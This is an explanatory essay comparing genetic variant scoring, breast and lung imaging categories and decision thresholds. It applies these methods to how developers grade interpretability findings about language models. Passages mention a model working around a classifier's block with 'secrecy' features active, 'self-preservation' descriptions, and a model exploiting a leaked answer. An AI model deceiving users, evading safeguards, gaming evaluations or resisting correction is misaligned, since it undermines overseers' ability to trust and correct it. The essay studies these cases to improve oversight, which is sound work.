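*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), which introduced the point system, describes two weaknesses in it. Adding points hides the Bayesian reasoning from the user. It also fixes the prior probability within a narrow range, even though a variant is less likely to be pathogenic in a healthy person than in a patient with symptoms.

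### One variant as evidence arrives

The table shows what happens as a laboratory gathers evidence about an invented variant that changes one building block of a protein. The variant's absence from databases earns only 1 point because laboratories now usually treat it as supporting evidence.

| Evidence added | Points | Total | Probability of being pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 10% |
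| Absent from population databases | +1 | 1 | 19% |
| Prediction programs agree that it is damaging | +1 | 2 | 32% |
| Several ill relatives carry it | +1 | 3 | 50% |
| It lies in a critical part of the protein with no known benign variants | +2 | 5 | 81% |
| An established laboratory test shows damage | +4 | 9 | 98.8% |
| The patient's symptoms are specific to the disease | +1 | 10 | 99.4% |

The variant is uncertain in each of the first five rows, although the probability that it is pathogenic rises from 10 to 81 per cent. The laboratory test then takes it past the threshold for likely pathogenic. If the test had instead shown a normal protein, the total would have fallen from 5 to 1 and the probability to 19 per cent. Under the 2015 rules, the conflicting evidence would have left the variant uncertain.

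The UK guidelines recommend using points, but they also require at least two criteria to move a variant out of the uncertain category, unless the variant is too common to cause the disease. Under the formula, a single very strong criterion gives a 97.5 per cent probability that the variant is pathogenic, but the variant stays uncertain until a second piece of evidence supports it. This protects against a mistake in the one criterion, which the formula does not account for.

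### Independence and double counting

Multiplying odds is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among pathogenic variants and also among benign ones, meaning that within each group, one result does not make another more likely. The points system assumes this, which makes it a naive Bayesian classifier.

Many prediction programs rely on how little a stretch of protein has changed during evolution, so they agree partly because they use the same evidence. If a laboratory gave each program a point, eight programs that used the same data and always agreed would raise the probability that an otherwise unstudied variant causes disease from 10 to 97.5 per cent, although only the first added information. Richards and colleagues therefore allow one point for prediction, however many programs a laboratory runs. If the programs disagree, the laboratory should leave them out.

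Patients can also be counted twice, because the same family may appear in several papers. Overlapping authors or hospitals are often the first clue. Another laboratory's verdict may rest on evidence that the scientist has already used. The 2015 guidelines allowed a point for a verdict from a reputable source whose evidence was unavailable, but Laner no longer accepts this criterion. He advises scientists to find the underlying evidence themselves, and to assume that the variant is not pathogenic and then try to refute that assumption.

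Laner also gives examples of errors in practice. In one, a laboratory counted both the prediction that a variant would destroy the gene's product and a functional result showing the same effect. At full strength, the two together would earn 12 points, although the functional result largely confirms the prediction.

Some overlaps are harder to see. In the worked example, the variant's location in the protein earned 2 points, but the prediction programs may also have used that location. If their prediction added no evidence beyond it, the total before the laboratory test should be 4 instead of 5, and the probability 68 per cent instead of 81.

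### Where the weights come from

Experts set the evidence strengths in the 2015 guidelines by judgement, but the points system lets researchers check them. They can run a test on variants that are already classified and see how often it flags the pathogenic and the benign ones. A test that flags 90 per cent of pathogenic variants and 5 per cent of benign ones multiplies the odds by 18, which is almost exactly the multiplier for strong evidence. If it flagged 40 per cent of the benign variants, the multiplier would be only 2.25, and a positive result would count as supporting evidence.

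Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) calibrated prediction programs in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019) offered guidance for laboratory tests in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*. This work depends on having many variants that geneticists have already classified with confidence by other means.

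### Subclasses and the draft standard

ACMG and AMP are now working with the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen, a programme that develops guidance on genes and variants, to replace the 2015 guidelines with a points-based standard called SVC v4.0. The new standard keeps the five categories but divides the uncertain one into VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high.

An early draft set the bands at 0 to 1 point for VUS-low, 2 to 3 for VUS-mid and 4 to 5 for VUS-high, according to ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note from the developers of a variant classification program. With a prior of 10 per cent, the probability that a variant causes disease is 10 to 19 per cent for VUS-low, 32 to 50 per cent for VUS-mid and 68 to 81 per cent for VUS-high. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance*, a study of a gene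 linked to Marfan syndrome, used nearly identical bands because there was little official guidance.

Laboratories already use subclasses, which the 2015 guidelines permit and the UK guidelines recommend for internal tracking. ClinVar accepts the three terms. Laboratories with long experience of subclasses find that later reclassification rates differ between them. Geneticists also grade uncertain variants from hot to cold. Laner calls one variant with 2 points a "cold VUS" at best, although a laboratory had reported it as likely pathogenic.

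Subclasses narrow the range of probabilities, but they do not distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. A variant with 4 points for and 4 against totals zero and is classed as VUS-low, as is a variant nobody has studied. To tell them apart, a doctor needs the list of criteria behind the total. The UK guidelines recommend putting the criteria and their strengths in an appendix to the report.

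The draft also changes how individual kinds of evidence are scored. In the early version, rarity earns no points, though some other criteria require it. A variant that is too common for the disease loses 1, 3 or 6 points, depending on how far its frequency exceeds the expected level. Scientists must choose a prediction program for each gene before they assess the variant, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they expect. If a variant might harm both the protein's structure and the way the cell assembles the gene's message, only the score for the more damaging effect counts.

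Caps also limit double counting. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format, gives the example of a variant that causes hereditary hearing loss. Observations of affected people add 2.5 points and new variants in patients add 3, but the combined 5.5 is capped at 5. Another 4 points for how specifically the evidence points to this gene and 7 from functional data bring the total to 16. Two reports of the same patient still count twice if their total stays below the cap.

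Both the UK guidelines and the draft require 6 points for likely pathogenic and 10 for pathogenic. The thresholds for benign variants are less settled. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, required −7 points for benign, the UK guidelines require −6, and the draft requires only −4. The 2015 guidelines never gave a probability of pathogenicity for benign variants. The original Bayesian model assumed 0.1 per cent, which a variant reaches at −7 points, while the draft uses 1 per cent, which it reaches at −4. A single negative point makes a variant likely benign in the draft, but *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* left such variants in the uncertain category.

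The ELLA developers expected SVC v4.0 in 2024, but its third pilot phase started only on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). The latest entries there, dated 24 July, list minor software changes and no final release. The pilot's calculator labels the framework a draft that is not for clinical use, so the bands could still change.

### What the pilot found

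An earlier phase of the pilot tested whether different laboratories would classify variants the same way. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues presented the results in March 2026 in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. They chose 30 variants to test particular parts of the draft and gave every participant the same evidence. Each variant received about 26 classifications from experienced curators, the specialists who assess variants.

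On a three-level scale, which merges pathogenic with likely pathogenic and benign with likely benign, agreement was above 90 per cent for 28 of the 30 variants. Agreement was lowest for a deletion that removes part of a protein and leaves the rest readable. It should have scored 7 points, and 16 curators called it likely pathogenic, but ten called it uncertain. This disagreement could determine whether doctors act on a patient's result.

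On a seven-level scale that included the VUS subclasses, agreement fell below 80 per cent for four variants. Three of them involved the loss of part of a protein, so the instructions for such changes seem to be at fault. The finer categories lowered agreement on the fourth. All 23 curators classed it as uncertain, but 18 chose VUS-high and five chose VUS-mid.

These results are encouraging for the subclasses, but the test was easier than ordinary practice. Laboratories normally have to find the evidence themselves, and the pilot removed this source of disagreement. None of the 30 variants was meant to be VUS-mid, so we learn little about how reliably curators would use the middle band. The pilot also measured agreement with the intended answers, not whether those answers were medically correct.

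In an earlier test, reported in *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, 2016), the laboratories agreed completely on only 34 per cent of 97 variants. In the pilot, all curators chose the same one of the five categories for 12 of the 30 variants, or 40 per cent. The two tests used different variants and conditions, but unanimity is harder to reach among 26 people than among nine laboratories, so the draft's more detailed instructions, the shared evidence or both probably helped.

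The curators also said whether they agreed with the category their points had produced. For four variants, more than a fifth of the curators objected. Three of these variants had been classed as likely benign because of a single negative point, and 23 per cent objected to one and 42 per cent to each of the other two. The only evidence was population data for two of the three and a computer prediction for the third.

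Their unease is reasonable, because the likely benign classification depends mostly on the prior probability of 10 per cent. A single negative point lowers that only to 5 per cent. A curator who doubts that 10 per cent is right for a particular variant has little other evidence to rely on. The UK's two-criterion rule would have kept all three variants uncertain unless someone found further evidence.

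Curators were less worried when a variant reached 8 points, enough to be classed as likely pathogenic, on what Biesecker and colleagues describe as prediction data only; 8 per cent objected. The 2015 guidelines advised against relying on predictions alone, so confidence in this type of evidence has grown markedly.

### An illustrative score for the blocked permissions setting

Interpretability also has graded scales. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank how well the evidence supports a feature's label, and Anthropic uses a scale from 1 to 10 to rate how clearly an internal state is linked to a choice. Each scale grades one aspect of a finding, whereas the genetic method combines several kinds of evidence for and against a conclusion.

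The blocked permissions setting is a good case to try this on, because features suggested secrecy while the verbalizer's output described a legitimate task. The scoring below is an illustration with invented numbers.

A geneticist would begin by stating what the evidence is supposed to show. Here it could support either of two claims. The first, which corresponds to classification, is that the "secrecy" features track concealment in general, which researchers could study across many transcripts. The second, which corresponds to interpretation, is that the model meant to hide something from the user in this session. The exercise scores the second claim because it is the one that would worry a developer. The last two rows of the table list experiments that could add evidence.

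| Evidence | Direction | Overlap with other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation were active as the model planned the workaround | For | One autoencoder extracted them all from the same activations, so they count once |
| The verbalizer's output called the task legitimate | Against | Partly correlated with the features, because it also comes from the model's activations |
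| The plan included a comment telling the user to add the setting | Against | Mostly independent, because anyone can read it without a feature label |
| Steering against the secrecy features and checking whether the workaround disappears | Depends on the result | Relies on the same labels as the features |
| Rerunning the session with a user who would object to the setting | Depends on the result | Mostly independent, because it measures what the model does |

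Several features can repeat the same information, as prediction programs can. The features may also overlap with the behaviour if, as Anthropic argues, they track the model getting around a check.

Steering is the closest equivalent to a laboratory function test, because it intervenes instead of observing. But steering with a feature wrongly named "secrecy" will not correct the name. It will show that the feature affects the workaround, but not that the workaround was deceptive. Rerunning the session with changed details is more like studying a family, since it shows whether the suspicious behaviour appears when concealment would be useful and disappears when it would not.

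Suppose each of the first three rows is worth 1 point. The total is −1, which gives a 5 per cent probability of deception with the genetic prior of 10 per cent. Under the draft standard, this would be classified as likely benign. If a researcher counted the features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation separately, the total would be +1 and the probability 19 per cent, which is VUS-low. The category would depend entirely on how the researcher counted overlapping features, and the likely benign classification would depend on a single point, as in the cases that troubled the curators.

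No one can yet say whether 1 point is the right weight, either. If a secrecy feature were active in 40 per cent of transcripts in which a model deceives a user and in 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts, the odds multiplier would be 40, which is worth about 5 points. But ordinary transcripts are the wrong comparison for a session in which a classifier has just blocked the model. If the feature were active in 20 per cent of honest attempts to work around a block, the multiplier would be only 2, and the finding would be worth about 1 point.

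To measure these rates, researchers would need many transcripts in which they knew whether the model meant to deceive. Geneticists can calibrate a new test on thousands of firmly classified variants, but interpretability researchers have no comparable collection, and deliberately planted faults are only a partial substitute. Researchers also lack a prior probability of deception, because the 10 per cent used in genetics was chosen for variants and has no bearing on how often a language model deceives its users.

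The 2015 working group's objection to using points is therefore stronger here. Researchers could still adopt the parts of the method that need no numbers. Before examining a suspicious session, they could write down the claim they want to test and choose which features and which verbalizer to use. Their report could then list the evidence on both sides and count findings from the same activations as one piece of evidence unless there is reason to think they are independent.

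## How imaging ties a category to a follow-up action

A genetic category indicates how likely a variant is to cause disease, and the doctor then has to decide what to do about it. In medical imaging, the category a radiologist assigns to a breast lump or lung nodule usually comes with both a range for the probability of cancer and a recommended next step, such as a biopsy or another scan in six months.

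### The BI-RADS categories

The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) covers mammograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast. The American College of Radiology published the first edition in 1993 and the current one, v2025, in late 2025. The table summarises the categories in the College's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
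|---|---|---|
| 0: incomplete | None given | More images now, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1: negative; 2: benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months |
| 4A: low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B: moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C: high suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5: highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
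| 6: cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

Every category from 4A to 5 leads to a biopsy, although the probability of cancer rises from just over 2 per cent to near certainty. The subdivisions still help a doctor interpret the biopsy. A benign result is unsurprising in category 4A, but in 4C it may mean that the needle missed the lesion. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) adds that the subdivisions make it easier to explain the risk and to check a clinic's accuracy.

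### "Incomplete" and "probably benign"

Categories 0 and 3 both leave the patient without a firm answer, but for different reasons. Category 0 has no assigned probability of cancer because the radiologist has not finished the assessment. Another view may show that a shadow on the mammogram is overlapping tissue, or an older mammogram may show that the shadow has been there for years.

Category 3 means the radiologist has finished the work-up and considers the finding almost certainly benign. A single mass with a sharp outline is a typical example. The radiologist waits because more images on the same day would add little, but a cancer is likely to change over the following months. *How to improve your breast cancer program*, a guide to BI-RADS reporting, warns against using category 3 for findings of indeterminate risk or as a substitute for a full work-up.

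The current edition also tightens the use of category 0. Radiologists must now specify whether they need new images or earlier ones. According to Minichetti and colleagues, if a finding already looks suspicious, radiologists should assign category 4 or 5 without delay rather than call it incomplete.

Radiologists recheck category 3 lesions on a schedule. *Clinical significance of interval changes in breast lesions initially categorized as probably benign*, a study of breast ultrasound, describes examinations at six and 12 months, then yearly if the lesion is stable. After 24 stable months, the radiologist moves the lesion to category 2. If it grows by more than 10 per cent on ultrasound or develops suspicious features, the usual advice is a prompt biopsy. In earlier studies, between 10 and 56 per cent of probably benign lesions that changed on mammograms were cancer, compared with 0 to 33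 per cent of those that changed on ultrasound.

Researchers who examine language models could borrow imaging's distinction between an unfinished examination (category 0) and a finished one that leaves some doubt (category 3). Genetics has a single "uncertain" category that doesn't separate the two. The emptied files would be a category 0 finding, because Anthropic doesn't describe rerunning the task with explicit permission to empty them. The "self-preservation" descriptions in Opus 5's notes are closer to category 3, because researchers examined them, found an ordinary explanation and recommended monitoring, though they gave no probability.

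The session with the leaked answer belongs in neither category. The model wrote down its reason for widening the confidence interval, so the finding is already suspicious. Delaying a decision until someone has studied the "cheating" features more closely would misuse the label "incomplete".

### How well the breast categories are calibrated

A category is calibrated if the share of its findings that turn out to be cancer falls within the stated range. The review *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a study of category 3 findings in women recalled for more images after screening. Over two years, 1.86 per cent of these findings proved to be cancer.

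This average risk is within the 2 per cent limit, but the risk of individual findings could be higher. If a quarter of the findings had a risk of only 0.5 per cent, the rest must have averaged 2.3 per cent, which is high enough for category 4A. Unless nearly every finding had a risk close to the limit, radiologists were probably putting some in category 3 that they should have biopsied.

The average cancer rate in category 3 cannot show whether radiologists overuse the category for harmless findings. Harmless findings put there by mistake lower the rate and suspicious ones raise it, so the two errors can cancel out. *BI-RADS 3*, a review of the category, calls it perhaps the hardest to use properly. It reports that radiologists later upgrade between 0.9 and 7.9 per cent of probably benign findings on mammograms to suspicious and send them for biopsy. It also cites research showing that, for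 both mammograms and MRI, radiologists disagree considerably about which findings belong in category 3.

The problem may be worse for MRI, where radiologists assign category 3 at their own discretion. *Breast lesions classified as probably benign (BI-RADS 3) on magnetic resonance imaging* notes that the cancer rate in this group is still debated. Cancer rates in the suspicious categories fit their stated limits better. In the MRI studies that Minichetti and colleagues cite, they were 2.5 to 14.2 per cent for 4A, 21.4 to 41.2 per cent for 4B and 77.2 to 83.3 per cent for 4C. Only the top of the 4A range is outside the limits.

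Such results can change the advice for a type of finding. Earlier editions generally put a single widened milk duct in category 4A, which meant a biopsy. Follow-up studies found a low risk of cancer in women who had no symptoms or other suspicious features, so radiologists can now call the duct benign in these cases.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) also makes the outcomes of initial category 3 assessments part of the basic audit, so clinics will have to check how they use the category. A clinic that finds cancer in 5 per cent of these cases will know that it is waiting too often. AI developers could likewise record every internal finding they judge probably harmless and later check how many preceded misconduct.

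### Size, type and growth in lung nodules

Lung nodules are small spots on a computed tomography (CT) scan. Most of the smallest ones are harmless, often lymph nodes or the remains of an old infection. Lung-RADS, another system from the American College of Radiology, is for people screened because they are at high risk of lung cancer. The Fleischner Society's 2017 guidelines are for adults aged 35 or over whose nodules are found on a scan done for another reason. They exclude people with known cancer or a suspected infection, who need closer follow-up.

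The table compares the advice for a single solid nodule on a first scan. It draws on the American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022) and, for the Fleischner rules, on Massachusetts General Hospital's *Management of Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Detected on Computed Tomography Images* (2017). The two systems' boundaries at 8 mm differ slightly.

| Average diameter | Lung-RADS | Fleischner rules, low-risk patient |
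|---|---|---|
| Below 6 mm | CT at 12 months | No routine follow-up |
| 6 to 8 mm | CT at 6 months | CT at 6 to 12 months, perhaps again at 18 to 24 |
| 8 to 15 mm | CT at 3 months | Consider CT, a PET/CT scan or biopsy at 3 months |
| 15 mm or more | Further tests or referral | As for 8 to 15 mm |

Neither system recommends an extra scan for the smallest nodules. The 12-month scan in Lung-RADS is the same one that a person with no nodules would have. The Fleischner Society used to recommend a scan at 12 months for nodules of 4 to 6 mm, but stopped after screening trials found a cancer risk well below 1 per cent, even in high-risk patients. The guidelines advise no follow-up when the estimated risk is below 1 per cent (Grewal and Mehta, 2018, *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules*). A suspicious shape or a position in the upper lobe can raise a small nodule's risk to between 1 and 5 per cent, which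 makes a scan at 12 months reasonable.

Follow-up depends on the type of nodule as well as its size. Some nodules look like a faint haze, which radiologists call ground glass, and any cancer in them usually grows slowly. Lung-RADS keeps a ground-glass nodule smaller than 30 mm in the benign category even if it is growing, whereas a solid nodule that has grown to 8 mm leads straight to further tests.

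Growth means an increase of more than 1.5 mm in average diameter within 12 months. A solid nodule that was absent from the previous scan needs a six-month follow-up if it measures at least 4 mm, rather than the usual 6 mm. If a nodule in the three-month category has not grown by the next scan, the patient has another scan six months later, then returns to yearly screening if the nodule is still stable.

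The length of the wait depends on how fast a cancer would grow. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, solid lung cancers typically double in volume every 100 to 400 days, while cancers in nodules with a ground-glass component may take three to five years. Because volume depends on the cube of the diameter, early growth is hard to see. A 7 mm nodule that doubles in volume every 200 days will measure about 7.8 mm after three months and 8.6 mm after six, so it will have grown by more than 1.5 mm at six months but not at three.

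A follow-up scan done too early can give false reassurance, because a cancer may not yet have grown measurably. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol of the Australian National Lung Cancer Screening Program* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 76 cancers found through screening, of which only 7 per cent had grown measurably at three months. Solid cancers smaller than 6 mm may show no growth for two years or more.

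Australia's programme bases the first follow-up on the estimated probability that a nodule is cancerous. A statistical model called PanCan calculates this from the nodule's size, type and position, and from patient details such as age and family history. The table shows the Australian rules beside early results from an international trial of 4,494 people that used PanCan in a similar way.

| Estimated risk of cancer | Next step in Australia | Cancer within two years in the trial |
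|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | CT at 24 months | 0.2% (8 of 3,381 people) |
| 1.5% to below 6% | CT at 12 months | 1.6% (10 of 621) |
| 6% to below 10% | CT at 6 months | 8% for everyone from 6% to below 30% |
| 10% to below 30% | CT at 3 months | Included in the row above |
| 30% or more | Referral to a specialist | 46% (58 of 125) |

The PanCan model ranks people well by risk. Three-quarters of them could wait two years, with eight cancers in 3,381 people. In the 1.5 to 6 per cent and 6 to 30 per cent groups, the observed rates are near the bottom of each range. The model may overestimate these risks, or most people in each group may have had estimates near the bottom of the range. The highest group also includes people whom a radiologist referred because of a suspicious appearance.

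Lung-RADS has done less well on calibration. *Malignancy estimation of Lung-RADS criteria for subsolid nodules on CT* (Chung, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reports that Lung-RADS proposed a cancer risk below 1 per cent for category 2 and above 15 per cent for category 4B. The 2022 table no longer gives probabilities for the categories, only the share of screened people who fall into each one.

Yee's *How accurate is Lung-RADS for categorizing nodules?* describes a study of 9,148 screening scans in which 3.9 per cent of category 3 nodules were cancer, about twice the usual estimate. The rates for the suspicious categories were 15.5 per cent for 4A, 36.3 per cent for 4B and 76.8 per cent for 4X, which is used for nodules with additional worrying features. The researchers suggested that their patients may have been at unusually high risk, or that earlier studies had underestimated how common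 these nodules are. The cancer rate still rose with each category, so a calibration error of this kind affects when to act more than whom to treat first.

### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a general rule for when a probability is high enough to justify action. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. *C* is the net harm of acting when the disease is absent, such as the pain and cost of an unnecessary biopsy. *B* is the net benefit of acting when the disease is present.

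expected gain from acting = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

Acting is worthwhile if the gain is positive, which means that *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

act if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

At a threshold of 2 per cent, *C* + *B* is 50 times *C*, so *B* is 49 times *C*. Of 50 patients at this threshold, one has cancer and 49 would have a needless biopsy. Someone who considers the biopsy barely worthwhile must judge the benefit to that one patient equal to the combined harm to the other 49.

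The American College of Radiology's table does not give figures for these harms and benefits, so the ratio is only inferred from the 2 per cent limit. A woman in category 3 who has no biopsy will have another examination in six months, so *B* is the benefit of finding a cancer some months sooner. If that delay does little damage, *B* is small, and the limit makes sense only if a needless biopsy does very little harm.

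Each action has its own threshold. The Fleischner Society recommends follow-up scans at a risk of about 1 per cent, which implies that *B* is about 99 times *C*. This threshold is low partly because a scan is less harmful than a biopsy. The Australian threshold for referral is 30 per cent, which implies that *B* is only about 2.3 times *C*. An immediate referral adds less benefit because a patient just below the threshold still has a scan in three months.

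Unlike in imaging, the threshold in genetics is hard to explain with this formula. If doctors act only on variants with at least a 90 per cent probability of being pathogenic, the formula implies that *C* is nine times *B*. That ratio might be reasonable for irreversible surgery, but not for an extra check-up. The 90 per cent figure is better understood as a standard of proof than as a judgement about harms and benefits.

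A radiologist can also recommend something other than the usual action for a category. According to AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management*, radiologists who wanted to biopsy a probably benign lesion once had to decide whether to move it to category 4 to justify the biopsy. Since the 2013 edition of BI-RADS, they have been able to leave it in category 3 and recommend the biopsy separately. The category then still reflects the lesion's estimated risk, even if the patient's circumstances call for a different action.

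### A table of actions for findings in language models

A developer could use the action threshold to decide how to respond to an internal finding. The example below uses three levels of severity, based on what would follow if the dangerous reading were correct:

- Minor harm is easy to correct, like the inflated total in the expense audit.
- Serious harm is limited but costly, such as the loss of records from a live database.
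- Extreme harm is widespread and irreversible.

The mildest response is to watch by measuring the same features again at fixed points in training. Repeating with a second method means running another test now, such as rerunning the session with different permissions. Restricting use could mean removing a tool or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Stopping means pausing training or withdrawing the model.

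The thresholds are invented. For restricting use, suppose *B* is one-ninth of *C* for minor harm, nine times *C* for serious harm and 99 times *C* for extreme harm. The formula then gives thresholds of 90, 10 and 1 per cent. Stopping use has a higher *C* than restricting it, so its thresholds depend on how much *B* and *C* each increase when use is stopped rather than restricted. If the increase in *B* is one-ninth of the increase in *C* for serious harm and nine times the increase in *C* for extreme harm, the thresholds are 90 and 10 per cent. Each cell shows the strongest justified response.

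| Probability that the dangerous reading is correct | Minor harm | Serious harm | Extreme harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | No follow-up | Watch at a fixed interval | Repeat with a second method |
| 1% to 10% | Watch at a fixed interval | Repeat with a second method | Restrict use |
| 10% to 90% | Repeat with a second method | Restrict use | Stop |
| Above 90% | Restrict use | Stop | Stop |

A VUS also has a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, but in routine care it should not change a patient's treatment. In the table, a finding in this range already warrants a restriction if the harm would be serious, and stopping if it would be extreme. The evidence for the finding is no stronger than for the variant, but a pause does far less harm than missing the danger. To justify leaving such a finding alone at 10 per cent, a developer would have to argue that the harm of a needless restriction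 is more than one-ninth of the benefit of a justified one.

Even so, not every alarm should stop a model. In the earlier example of rare deception, a flagged transcript had only about a 1 per cent probability of containing deception, which is too low to justify stopping in any column. Needless pauses have downsides, as unneeded follow-up does in medicine, and *C* has to include them.

The formula is also less useful when the possible harm is enormous. If *B* is a million times *C*, the threshold is one in a million, and almost any finding will exceed it. Current tools cannot distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand. The estimate of the verbalizer's specificity, for example, came from only 50 transcripts. A developer who claims that the stakes are this high therefore needs evidence for the severity as well as for the finding. Otherwise, the threshold will justify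 stopping no matter what the researchers find.

For the blocked permissions setting, the invented scores gave a 5 per cent probability of deception if the overlapping features counted once and 19 per cent if they counted separately. If deception there could cause serious harm, the appropriate follow-up would be a second method at 5 per cent and a restriction at 19 per cent. Because the disagreement over counting would then affect the decision, rerunning the session with a user who objects to the setting would be worthwhile. For the emptied files, supplying the missing deletion tool takes so little effort that the threshold for doing it is close to zero.

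As in BI-RADS, taking an action doesn't require changing the label. A developer worried about the consequences could restrict a model because of a probably harmless finding and still describe the finding as probably harmless. Calling the finding "deception" to justify the restriction would make later estimates less reliable.

Monitoring also needs rules set in advance. For the "self-preservation" descriptions, a developer could plan to repeat the same verbalizer readings at every major training checkpoint. First-person wishes to survive, or notes that the task did not allow, could trigger a test with a second method. If the readings stayed the same over several checks, the developer could check less often, as doctors do with a stable nodule. The checks would have to be far enough apart for training to produce a visible change, since otherwise the readings could match simply because little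 training had taken place. A developer may not be able to wait that long.

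## When an unsought or uncertain result should be reported

After specialists have graded a finding and chosen a follow-up, they still have to decide whom to tell. In medicine, that decision depends largely on the reason for the test.

A symptomatic test looks for the cause of an existing problem, such as a faulty gene in a patient with heart disease. A screening test looks for disease in people who feel well. An incidental finding turns up during a test for something else, such as a lump on the adrenal gland that a radiologist notices on an abdominal scan done after an accident. The same abnormality can be found in all three ways, but the prior probability that it is dangerous differs, and so does the meaning of the result.

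### The rules for uncertain variants

For decades, laboratories made their own policies on when to report a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), according to the geneticist Heidi Rehm, a coauthor of the guidance that ACMG (2026) announced in July. In that guidance, Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting a VUS if the patient has symptoms and the variant is relevant to those symptoms. If a person has no symptoms, laboratories should generally leave it out.

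Reporting a VUS to a patient with symptoms lets doctors gather more evidence. They can test the parents to see whether the variant is new, test other relatives, or measure the enzyme that the gene produces. Many disease-causing variants occur in only one family, so if the laboratory doesn't report the variant, nobody may ever collect this evidence.

The variant still has to fit the patient's symptoms. About a third of reports from multigene panels, which test many genes at once, include a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), and broader panels find more of them. For whole-genome sequencing, Mighton and colleagues advise laboratories to omit variants that match the symptoms poorly or list them in a separate part of the report. To judge the match, the laboratory needs a detailed description of the symptoms from the doctor. If it knows little about the patient, it may have to report more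 variants to avoid leaving out a relevant one.

The advice against reporting covers population screening for cancer or heart disease, sequencing healthy newborns, and carrier screening of one person before or during pregnancy. A strong family history raises the prior probability even in someone who is well, so it is a reason to consider reporting.

There are exceptions for variants in the VUS-high subclass, provided that the person has had education before the test, explicit consent and genetic counselling. A laboratory could report such a variant in the following situations:

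- In carrier screening, the person's reproductive partner has a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in the same gene.
- In population screening, the condition is one that doctors can do a great deal about.
- In a test of how someone will respond to a drug, the possible reaction is severely toxic.
- In prenatal testing, symptoms are hard to see and the parents have decisions to make.
- In newborn screening, the baby's other copy of the gene has a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and another test can confirm the disease.

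The carrier exception exists because a child could inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. A partner's variant therefore makes it more important to know whether the VUS causes disease, though it doesn't make that any more likely. The exception creates little extra work because it is rare for both partners to have a result in the same gene.

Even when a laboratory leaves a variant out of a patient's report, Mighton and colleagues want it to submit the variant and the evidence to ClinVar so that other laboratories can use them.

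### What the survey found

Before completing the guidance, the working group surveyed 828 people in 43 countries. Most agreed with its proposals in every testing scenario except microarray testing after birth, which looks for missing or duplicated stretches of DNA. In that scenario, only 46 per cent agreed that laboratories should withhold a VUS unrelated to symptoms or family history.

Patients and patient organisations generally wanted laboratories to report a VUS in more scenarios than clinicians or laboratory staff did. But this group had only 36 people, and the researchers recruited them through advocacy organisations, not clinics, so these respondents may be more comfortable with detailed genetic information than most patients. The full sample was self-selected, and 62 per cent were from the United States. Respondents were also reacting to recommendations that experts had already drafted,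 which may have encouraged them to agree.

The survey is therefore better evidence of professional opinion than of what patients want. The difference between the groups is still plausible, because laboratories and clinicians have to do the follow-up work, while a patient with an unexplained illness may consider a weak lead better than none.

### How the prior changes the result

At the usual prior of 10 per cent, a variant with six points has a 90 per cent probability of causing disease, which is enough for the label "likely pathogenic". Six points multiply the odds by about 81, so with a prior of only 1 per cent, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 81 to 99, a probability of 45 per cent. The table applies the same formula to other scores.

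| Points | Label under the draft standard | Prior of 10% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | VUS-mid | 32% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | VUS-high | 81% | 28% | 3.7% |
| 6 | Likely pathogenic | 90% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 10 | Pathogenic | 99.4% | 94% | 60% |

A variant with five points of evidence is probably harmful if the prior probability that it is harmful is 10 per cent, but probably harmless if that prior is 1 per cent. To reach a 90 per cent probability of being harmful, a variant needs 10 points at a prior of 1 per cent and 13 points at a prior of 0.1 per cent.

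The two lower priors are illustrations, since the right figure depends on the gene and on who takes the test. But for the same evidence, a lower prior means a lower probability that the variant is pathogenic, and Mighton and colleagues write that the prior probability strongly guided their recommendations. The points system keeps the prior at 10 per cent, so it classifies a six-point variant as "likely pathogenic" even when a laboratory finds it in a healthy person.

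Anyone who adjusts the prior also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a scientist has already used the patient's symptoms to justify a higher prior, they should not also add a point because those symptoms match the gene.

### The list of secondary findings

A laboratory that sequences a patient's whole genome to explain a heart problem could also check genes linked to hereditary cancer. Results from such a deliberate extra check are called secondary findings. The ACMG keeps a list of genes worth checking, most recently updated in *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025).

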